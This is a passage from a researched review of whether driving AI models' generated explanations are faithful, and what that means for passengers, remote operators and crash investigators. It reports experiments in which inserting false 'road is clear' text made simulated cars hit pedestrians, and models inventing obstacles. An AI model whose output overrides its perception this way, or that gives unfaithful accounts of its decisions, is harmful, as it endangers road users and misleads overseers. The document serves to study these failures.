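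On another route, Alpamayo-1.5 described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals, and the car got stuck and never finished in four attempts. When the researchers replaced the model's text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished all four times. The invented text was at least partly responsible for what the car did here, so the explanation was faithful even though the obstacles didn't exist.

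The text's influence could also be dangerous. The researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and kept inserting text saying the road was clear. Without this text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Result with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | No effect on the car's behaviour |

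The researchers conclude that the text can override the images when the obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view. With four runs each, the two pedestrian results are too close to tell apart, but they clearly differ from the results for the stopped car.

The Alpamayo models learned to drive from real recordings, so simulated images are unfamiliar to them. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weakens the models' vision and gives the text more influence than it would have on a real road, so the effect sizes are probably upper limits. By the same reasoning, fog or a dirty lens might also give the text more influence, just when the text is most likely to be wrong. None of these studies tested that.

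They describe a trade-off. The more the text influences the steering, the better it explains what the car does, but the more harm its errors can do. ORION's errors show why a developer might want to limit that influence. In scenes with a pedestrian, 60% to 72% of its texts mentioned objects that weren't there, even without counting a phantom car that appeared regularly. For the Alpamayo models, the figure was 3% to 21%. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION got the colour right only 54% of the time, although the weather was clear and it had learned to drive in this simulator.

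*CausalDriveBench* reports a contrary result for Alpamayo-1.5. Replacing the model's reasoning with texts calling for incompatible manoeuvres did not change the path at all. But the test used only one scene, where the images may have had more influence than the text.

The same study compared how well 13 models answered questions about cause and effect in traffic with how accurately they planned. It found a correlation of −0.1 and concluded that the two abilities are unrelated. This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The study also described a changed situation in the prompt and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, compared with 34% for Alpamayo-1.5.

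### When replaced reasoning does change the decision

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found the strongest effect of text in a driving model. The team, from the Chinese car maker Li Auto, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the first, the model chooses which way the car should go in an underground car park, for instance by following an exit sign. In the second, it plans a path of five points towards a target, such as a place near a silver SUV.

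Replacing the model's reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene cut its F1 score on the car-park task from 72.14 to 11.84. The mismatched text might simply have confused the model, so the researchers also tried the model's own reasoning with only the directions inverted. The score was still only 16.80.

On the path task, the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and the inverted directions raised it to 1.88. So the same model followed its text closely when naming a direction but hardly at all when planning a path.

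The format of the car-park task probably explains much of this. The reasoning ends with a statement such as "the navigation decision is to turn right", and the answer then repeats the direction. Inverting the directions changes the words that the answer repeats, so the experiment can't rule out copying. Lin and colleagues nevertheless take the result as proof that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning rather than surface patterns in the words.

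Lin and colleagues also measured how much each input raised the model's probability of giving the correct decision:

contribution of the reasoning = log p(decision | image, prompt, reasoning) − log p(decision | image, prompt, padding),

where the padding is a string of empty tokens of the same length. For the image, they compared the real picture with a black one in the same way. In the car-park task, the reasoning contributed 1.81 and the image 0.25. If the logarithms are natural, the reasoning made the correct decision about six times as probable on average (e^1.81), and the image about 1.3 times. In the path task, the image contributed 0.48 and the reasoning 0.09, or factors of about 1.6 and 1.1.

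Lin and colleagues then trained a version that makes its decision first and writes the explanation afterwards. It did slightly better, with an F1 score of 74.50 and a path error of 1.80 metres. Black images also reduced its confidence more, so it seemed to rely more on the camera. They recommend this order for capable models. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it can't influence it, so a wrong sentence can't cause a wrong turn. The explanation might still describe the reasons accurately if the model draws on the same internal information for both, but they did not test that.

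Two studies of robot arms help explain when the text matters. Both use DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes reasoning before each short series of movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the model instructions that named the wrong object, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". Its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the correct one, the success rate recovered by 47.8 points. When they gave the correct instruction but put the wrong object in the reasoning, the success rate fell by 20.8 points.

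*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports much weaker effects on the same model. Replacing "grasp" with "release" as the chosen action in the text changed how closely the gripper approached the object by only 0.1 millimetres. None of the edits had a detectable effect on the approach.

The difference may come from what the text added. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks that share a single scene, so the picture can't show which task the robot should do. Once the instruction was wrong, only the reasoning named the right object. When a robot is already reaching for an object, the picture and the instruction probably determine its next movement, and the text adds little. If that is right, a driving model's text should matter most when it contains information that the other inputs lack. On an ordinary road, the route and motion history already determine most of the path, which would fit the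 finding that losing its text made little difference to Alpamayo-1.5.

### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the model's decisions. An annotator reviewed 200 samples, comparing an Alpamayo model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model often planned more accurate paths even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved, so path accuracy and reasoning quality were not completely unrelated.

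The researchers then trained a planner to keep its text consistent. The planner writes a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and then plans a path. A separate model, Pinocchio, checks five pairs: the description against the image, the justification against the description, the manoeuvre against the justification, and the path against both the manoeuvre and the justification. The researchers count a text as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Training with these checks as a reward gave the planner a faithfulness score 4% higher than a standard method for matching text to actions did, and 18% higher than training on path error alone did. On images edited to show rare events, the planner responded 1.6 times as much as an existing leading model.

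Foutter and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. AutoVLA would do well on a check that compares the stated direction with the path, but its path hardly changed when Manalu and colleagues changed its decision. A planner could pass all five of Pinocchio's checks and still compute its path from the motion history.

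## Passengers and remote operators who are given a wrong explanation

Companies that build driving models want them to explain themselves in words, mainly to win people's trust and to help engineers find faults. In Fortune's *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* (2023), Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, called language a powerful way to make a driving AI safe, understandable and relatable. He was describing LINGO-1, which answers customers' questions about the car's driving. In its own announcement, Wayve said that language would speed up development and build trust in AI decision-making. Its next model, LINGO-2, plans a path and also comments on its decisions. In the LINGO-2 announcement, carried by Automotive World, Wayve again promised explanations that would build confidence and trust.

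NVIDIA called explainability "critical to scaling trust and safety" when it announced the Alpamayo models. In *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), the company claims that Alpamayo-1.5's explanations improve safety auditing. Yet when Manalu and colleagues deleted that model's explanation, its planned path changed no more than when they reworded it.

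NVIDIA wrote its guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger successor, for engineers. It recommends using the model's written reasoning to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. The model can also draw boxes around the objects it mentions, so a reviewer can check which ones the text refers to. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, the full model is meant for training smaller models that run in cars, not for running in a car itself. An engineer can replay a recording and compare it with the text, but a passenger has no time to do this.

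The developer Motional disagrees with this approach and warns that natural-language explanations are understandable but may not be accurate. Its system, CW-Net, displays concepts such as "Close to Cyclist", and Motional says the car's final decision uses only these concepts. If so, the display is faithful to how the car decides, though a bad camera image could still produce the wrong concept.

Two research prototypes show how language models might write for passengers. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses one network to drive a simulated car and a separate language model to write short justifications. *What's Happening* (2025) reports that another prototype, which explains the car's actions in speech, text and pictures, raised passengers' trust by over 30% in ordinary driving. Trust also rose in low visibility,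 but that is an improvement only if the car can cope with low visibility. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) gives Tesla and Waymo as examples of cars already on the road with explanation displays.

### Errors that a passenger can see

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when the explanation is wrong but the driving is right. They showed 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 24, videos of a simulated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only the explanation, which people both heard and read on the dashboard, differed:

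- an accurate version, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road";
- a version with the wrong reason, such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road";
- a version with the wrong action and the wrong reason, such as "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

After each video, people gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
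|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car (%) | 36.5 | 24.3 | 16.0 |

Every difference between versions was statistically significant. The researchers were surprised that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving, even though the driving never changed. But a passenger who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has some reason to worry about what else the car has misidentified. Whether that worry is justified depends on the design. In Braoui and colleagues' prototype, a mistake by the language model would reveal little about the network that drives.

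Confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points when the stated action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it. Comfort fell by 0.38 points, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the researchers' statement that people were "far less comfortable" in these cases is too strong.

The study probably overstates how easily passengers notice errors. Participants saw the same scene three times with different explanations and could compare them, whereas a passenger hears one explanation once. The researchers also wrote the errors to contradict the video. A model that falls back on its language prior when the camera fails would more often write something like "the road ahead is clear". On most roads, a passenger who looked up would see a clear road and might trust the car more. The text would be visibly wrong only when something was in the way, which is when the passenger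 has the least time to react.

Kaufman and colleagues advise car makers to deploy explanations only when confident of their accuracy, "or potentially not at all". Their study can't support leaving explanations out altogether, because no participant saw the car without one. The researchers leave that comparison to future work.

A vague explanation can hide an error that a specific one would expose. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested spoken explanations on 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Some were vague enough to conceal the perception system's mistakes, while others named the object, as in "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". People felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. They also felt a stronger urge to take over when specific explanations revealed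 many mistakes than when explanations were vague.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of specificity itself. According to the abstract, vague explanations lowered perceived safety, but according to the introduction, the effect was not significant. The finding about anxiety is clearer, and it might lead a developer who tests only for passenger comfort to choose vague explanations for a car that often misperceives things. Because models can produce general advice without an image, vague explanations would also hide a failed camera particularly well.

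### Claims that a person cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly could not check what they read, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, which differed in the text that came with the answer.

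| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but accepted wrong answers just as often. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points, so the fall from 54.2%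 to 46.9% could be chance.

People were also poor at recognising which text explained the answer. One model, DeepSeek R1, produced the answers, and another, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so those arguments were not a record of how R1 had reached its answer. People rated 83.0% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI got there, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning. In a car, a fluent justification from a separate model might likewise satisfy passengers better than the text the planner had used.

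Other work suggests that people commonly trust faulty explanations. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when they saw each on its own. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, describes a neuroradiology study in which participants deferred to GPT-4's fluent, detailed rationales even when its recommendations were wrong. Trust can fall quickly, though, once people notice an error. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of explanations for software testers, a single invented explanation markedly lowered ratings.

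### What a remote operator can see

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) distinguishes between remote operators monitoring a driverless car, assisting it (for example by choosing one of several paths it offers) and driving it. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who waits for a notification, connects to the car and assesses the situation from the data it sends. Because the operator joins partway through an event, they may be tempted to rely on a written explanation. For example, an operator who reads "stopped for roadworks" may start by looking for roadworks.

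A passenger can look out of the window, while a remote operator may see only the feed that misled the model. Whether passengers can catch a wrong explanation that operators would miss depends on the fault. The table below is an inference from how each fault works, not the result of an experiment.

| Fault | Passenger looking outside | Operator watching the car's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Sees the road | Sees that the picture is missing |
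| Dirty lens or glare on one camera | Usually sees the road | Sees the damage but not what it hides |
| Thick fog | Sees little | Sees little |
| Frozen feed | Sees the road as it is now | Sees a normal road that is out of date |

A black frame is the easiest fault for an operator to recognise, provided the screen shows the picture the model received. A frozen feed is much harder to recognise because the text matches the picture. Fog makes it hard for both the passenger and the operator to check the explanation, and it sharply lowered people's accuracy on DriveBench's questions.

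Some passengers will also be reading or asleep, and so unable to check an explanation against the road. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* that blind and visually impaired passengers may be unable to use visual displays and cannot intervene in an emergency. Even a passenger who is watching the road can check only whether an explanation fits the scene, not whether it is faithful.

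The studies of people are consistent with the idea that how people respond to a wrong explanation depends on whether they can check it. Kaufman and colleagues' participants could see the road and rated the car lower for errors, while most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not verify the answers and accepted about half of the wrong ones. However, the two studies differ in task, errors and measure, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Palod and colleagues' data allow a better comparison. Among people who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly, and those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly. Knowing the subject made more difference than any type of explanation, although some of these subgroups may contain only about a dozen judgements.

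No published study seems to have given remote operators wrong generated explanations, or given either passengers or operators explanations that a model produced from degraded or black images. Kaufman and colleagues scripted their errors, and Omeiza and colleagues generated explanations from simulator data and then edited them. The existing evidence makes it plausible that an operator would accept a fluent false account of a scene that the feed doesn't show clearly, but it gives no basis for estimating how often that would happen or how often it would lead to a wrong command.

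### Explanations that admit doubt

A car could state how certain it is, or report that a camera is blocked. Most of the evidence for doing so concerns people in the driver's seat. Omeiza and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which an animated heartbeat showed how uncertain the automation was. The display helped people match their trust to the system's abilities and made them more aware of the situation. In another experiment, a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved how well people took over. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which concerns people answering questions together with an AI, cites research with the similar conclusion that explanations improve people's reliance on an AI when they show where and why it might fail.

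Showing a confidence score doesn't always improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The score also has to fall when the image gets worse. Qwen3.5-9B's score seems to have barely changed under glare, so displaying it would have reassured passengers while the image was degraded.

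Developers who want to please people may also be tempted to display more confidence than is warranted. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested ways of showing pedestrians how confident a car was that it would give way. Pedestrians preferred an explicit display to a hint in the car's movement, and they viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher. A message such as "front camera blocked" is harder to inflate, and software that checks the image can trigger it without using the language model's confidence.

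Such messages have drawbacks too. Kaufman and colleagues warn that in cars that sometimes need a human to take over, a person who has lost trust in the car may grab the wheel at the wrong moment. Frequent warnings may also become annoying or lose their effect. Colley and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on how much information to give. They played three amounts of spoken information and sounds to 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, in videos of an automated ride. Trust rose when the car gave more information, but the benefit levelled off at the middle amount, which covered manoeuvres and route updates but not sights along the way. The study doesn't measure tolerance for warnings, since none of the messages reported a sensor fault. The lowest amount also seems to have been little more than a start sound and a stop sound, so almost any added information might have raised trust.

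False warnings could add up quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose a car gives the passenger an explanation once a minute during a 20-minute ride, and 3.5% of those explanations are false reports that the model can't see. That was the lowest false refusal rate among Ahmed and colleagues' four retrained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they did not test on driving. If the errors are independent, the passenger has about a 51% chance of hearing at least one false report per ride. At the four copies' average rate of 14.8%, the chance is about 96%.

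A passenger in a car without a steering wheel can do little with an accurate warning except worry or ask the car to stop, but a remote operator can switch to another camera or refuse to approve a path. It may therefore make sense to report every camera fault to the operator, and to tell the passenger only when a fault is about to make the car slow down or stop. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

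## Generated explanations as evidence for regulators and crash investigators

After a crash, investigators depend heavily on what the car recorded. If the car's model generated explanations, the log may contain a sentence giving a reason for each manoeuvre. None of the main rules on automated vehicles requires manufacturers to generate or store these explanations, though several require them to deal with failing sensors and record system failures.

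### The rules and their status

A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the newest rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to two agreements on vehicle rules. Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale, as in Europe. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own law.

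Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the vote as an approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
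|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping with a driver in the car | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems generally | Adopted by the forum, not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems generally | Adopted by the forum, needs national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force, as amended |
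| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Passed, depends on detailed regulations |
| US Standing General Order | Reports of crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | In use since 2021, as amended |

### Blocked and failed sensors

Regulation No. 157 deals most directly with poor visibility. It requires the manufacturer to have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. For example, the car might slow down, hand control back to the driver or prevent the system from being switched on. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to detect faults in its own driving system and respond safely.

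The new UN rules rely on a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This approach lets an assessor request black-image test results for a car that plans with a driving VLA, but it does not make the test standard.

The UK Act requires that a self-driving vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it, and leaves the technical detail to regulations. The US order concerns what companies report after a crash and does not require detection of a blocked sensor. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can still investigate a failure to detect one as a safety defect.

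Unlike a dead camera, a camera dazzled by a low sun has working hardware, so a check for failed hardware may not detect the problem. A duty to detect faults therefore does not necessarily cover glare, but Regulation No. 157's duty on sensor range does.

### What the recorders store

Cars approved under Regulation No. 157 carry a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which records events rather than pictures. These events include switching automated driving on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures. For each event, the DSSAD stores a flag, a reason code where one applies, the date, and a time accurate to within one second.

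TRL, a British transport research company, compares this system to an aircraft's black box and includes sensor faults among the severe failures. EU Regulation 2022/1426 lists similar events for fully automated vehicles and adds messages between the car and a remote operator.

A UN working party agreed that the primary purpose of these systems was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The working party accepted that others might use the data to decide liability.

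Regulation No. 185 may also give investigators images. A proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. At 50 km/h, that would cover the last 97 metres before a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party amended the recording specifications again before the June vote, so the final interval may differ.

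In February 2026, the UN group on data recorders agreed on definitions for recording detected objects, according to its notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A list of detected objects would help show whether the car had detected a van in its lane, whatever its generated text contained.

Ordinary cars also have an *event data recorder*, which saves information such as speed and braking around a crash. European Union rules require the recorder to store any failure of a sensor or system that supplies this information. The requirement covers only the recorder's own data sources, so the record probably would not show that a driving camera was dazzled.

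### Whether any rule asks for a reason in words

The reason codes in Regulation No. 157 come from a fixed list. A code can show that the car asked the driver to take over because of a system failure, but there is no code for why the car kept its speed. The closest thing to a written reason is the narrative field on the US order's reporting form, which the company fills in after the crash with a description of the crash rather than the model's reasoning.

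The UK Act makes it an offence for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them safety information that is false or misleading. A company can accurately report that its model wrote a particular sentence even if the sentence is false, but it might be misleading the authorities if it presents that sentence as the reason for the manoeuvre.

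The EU AI Act's requirements on automatic logging and instructions for users do not bind car makers directly. The Act classes AI safety components in many products as high-risk, but only a few of its articles apply to products covered by vehicle type-approval law. However, the European Commission must take the logging and instruction requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

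The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but only for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, not driving. Providers of a voice assistant that is separate from the driving system may have another duty, to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI. A provider could meet that duty even if the assistant gave a false account of why the car braked.

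### The investigation of Tesla's camera warnings

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise, over crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation is relevant here because it concerns whether a car can detect degraded camera input and warn someone in time. It is not about generated explanations, and NHTSA's published documents do not allege that FSD produced any.

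The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, the software meant to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. The investigation began with four reported crashes, and by March 2026 NHTSA was examining nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the warning was late or missing, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

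NHTSA says this evidence raises concerns, which is weaker than finding that the defect exists. Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request, and expanded its scope from about 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million. In the opening notice, NHTSA added six recent incidents for review and raised concerns about both the original detection software and the updated version.

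In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for the confidence value at which each alert appears, what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real cases. Ahmed and colleagues met the same trade-off when they trained models to decline to answer.

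Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The extension covered the data on individual crashes. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis.

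### A hypothetical crash log

In a hypothetical crash, a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h in low evening sun hits a stationary van at 18:42:10. Its log contains the car's speed and planned path, and a sentence generated at 18:42:08, "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear." The log contains no camera frames.

A model can write that the lane is clear when glare has hidden the van, when the camera image is black, or when a frozen feed still shows an empty lane. An investigator who took that sentence as an observation might conclude that the lane was clear two seconds before the crash. The van would then have pulled out when the car was about 28 metres away, and the van's driver would seem to be at fault.

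A more sceptical investigator might reject the sentence and conclude that the model had a good picture of the van but failed to recognise it. The manufacturer would then retrain the model, when the actual fault was a camera feed that nobody was checking. Either investigator might also assume that the car kept its speed because of the sentence, but results for several driving VLAs suggest that it could have done so because of its motion history.

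The table shows which stored items would help to test these conclusions.

| Stored item | What an investigator could check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames as the model received them | Whether the van was visible | Whether the model used the frames |
| Camera-fault flags | Whether the car had detected a fault | Whether there was a fault it missed, such as glare |
| Time stamps for each frame, sentence and path | Whether the picture was out of date, and whether the sentence came before the path | Whether the sentence affected the path |
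| The exact text, including the prompt | What the model wrote, and what a passenger or operator could have read | Whether the text was true |
| Motion history, route and model version | How the model behaves when rerun on the same inputs | Little, if the rerun reproduces the original output |

The recorder has to save the frames that reached the model. If it saves pictures straight from the camera while a software fault keeps feeding the model the same old frame, the saved pictures would show a van that was missing from the model's input, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. Storing a short code computed from each frame the model processes would expose the mismatch, because the code would stay the same while the saved pictures changed.

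Time stamps also have to be more precise than Regulation No. 157 requires. If separate clocks recorded the sentence and the collision, each with an error of up to one second, the true gap between them could be from zero to four seconds. The car could have been anywhere from 0 to 56 metres from the van when the model wrote that the lane was clear. If the model processes several frames per second, an investigator also could not tell which frame went with the sentence.

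With all of these items, an investigator could rerun the model with black frames to see whether the frames affected the sentence, and without the sentence to see whether it affected the speed. Researchers have done this with driving VLAs. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that such reruns can reproduce a path exactly. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the investigator would need the stored random seed or many reruns.

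Without the frames, the value of the sentence depends on how often the model writes it when it cannot see. Suppose the investigator starts by thinking it equally likely that the model received a picture of a clear lane and that it received a black frame. If the model writes "the lane ahead is clear" with probability p given the clear lane, and q given the black frame, the sentence changes the probability of the clear lane from 50% to

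p / (p + q).

Let p be 90%. The best available stand-in for q is how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about blank pictures in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, which did not involve driving. Before it was trained to decline, the model answered 73.9% of the time, so the sentence would raise the probability only to 55%. After training, it answered 0.4% of the time, and the sentence would raise the probability to over 99%.

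For a frozen feed, a better stand-in is the rate for a wrong picture of the right kind, which was 24.4% after training and gives 79%. These figures assume that every such answer would be "the lane ahead is clear", so they understate the sentence's value as evidence. But they show that the same words can be strong evidence from one model and nearly worthless from another. An investigator would need the manufacturer's test results for that model and that kind of fault.

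### Keeping the text as evidence

The best reason to keep generated text is that somebody may have relied on it. If a remote operator approved a path after reading "the lane ahead is clear", the sentence helps explain the operator's decision even if it doesn't explain the car's. NHTSA already treats what a driver was shown as evidence. In its letter to Tesla, the agency requested recreations of the in-car display before and during each crash, along with video, logs from the car's internal network and renderings of the planned path. The letter defines "document" to include data processing inputs and outputs, which seems broad enough to cover generated text if a manufacturer had kept it.

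The generated text may also have helped cause the crash, as when false text about a clear road led Alpamayo-1.5 to hit simulated pedestrians. An investigator with only the frames and the car's path from such a crash would see the car drive into a visible pedestrian but would have no evidence of why.

False explanations can also be useful evidence if the camera frames are available for comparison. If a model describes a clear lane when the frame is full of glare, that is direct evidence that it did not respond to the failing camera. Regulators could count such mismatches across a fleet before anyone is hurt.

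Generated explanations need little storage. A 200-character sentence generated ten times a second takes up about 7 megabytes an hour, while a single uncompressed set of six frames, each 1600 by 900 pixels, takes up about 26. This difference creates a risk that a manufacturer looking to save space will keep the text and discard the frames, leaving investigators of the hypothetical crash with only the log.

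One argument against keeping the generated text is that investigators who read a fluent reason early on may look for evidence that fits it. People are often poor at recognising which text explains an AI's answer. Investigators are trained to doubt witnesses, but they may trust a time-stamped log more because it looks like a measurement. False text can also hurt the manufacturer. If the log describes a pedestrian who wasn't there, like the objects that ORION invented, it could make a car that behaved reasonably look reckless.

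If regulators and courts treated the text as evidence, it could also get worse, because developers would have a reason to train models to write explanations that read well after a crash. Training for consistency between text and path, as Foutter and colleagues did, could make the text more accurate, but it could also make the text match the path better while still omitting the real cause.

These objections are strongest when the text is stored alone or treated as an account of the car's reasons. They are much weaker when the frames, flags and inputs are stored with it, because an investigator can then check each sentence against them. It therefore seems better to keep the exact text, label it as model output, and require that the model's input frames be kept with it. Deleting the text would prevent some mistakes but also destroy the record of what a passenger or operator was told.

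If someone asks the model the day after a crash why the car kept its speed, the model generates a new answer. That answer had no part in the driving and may differ from what the model wrote at the time. Investigators can use such answers to study how the model behaves, but not as a record of the crash. A company that submits one should say when and how it generated the text.
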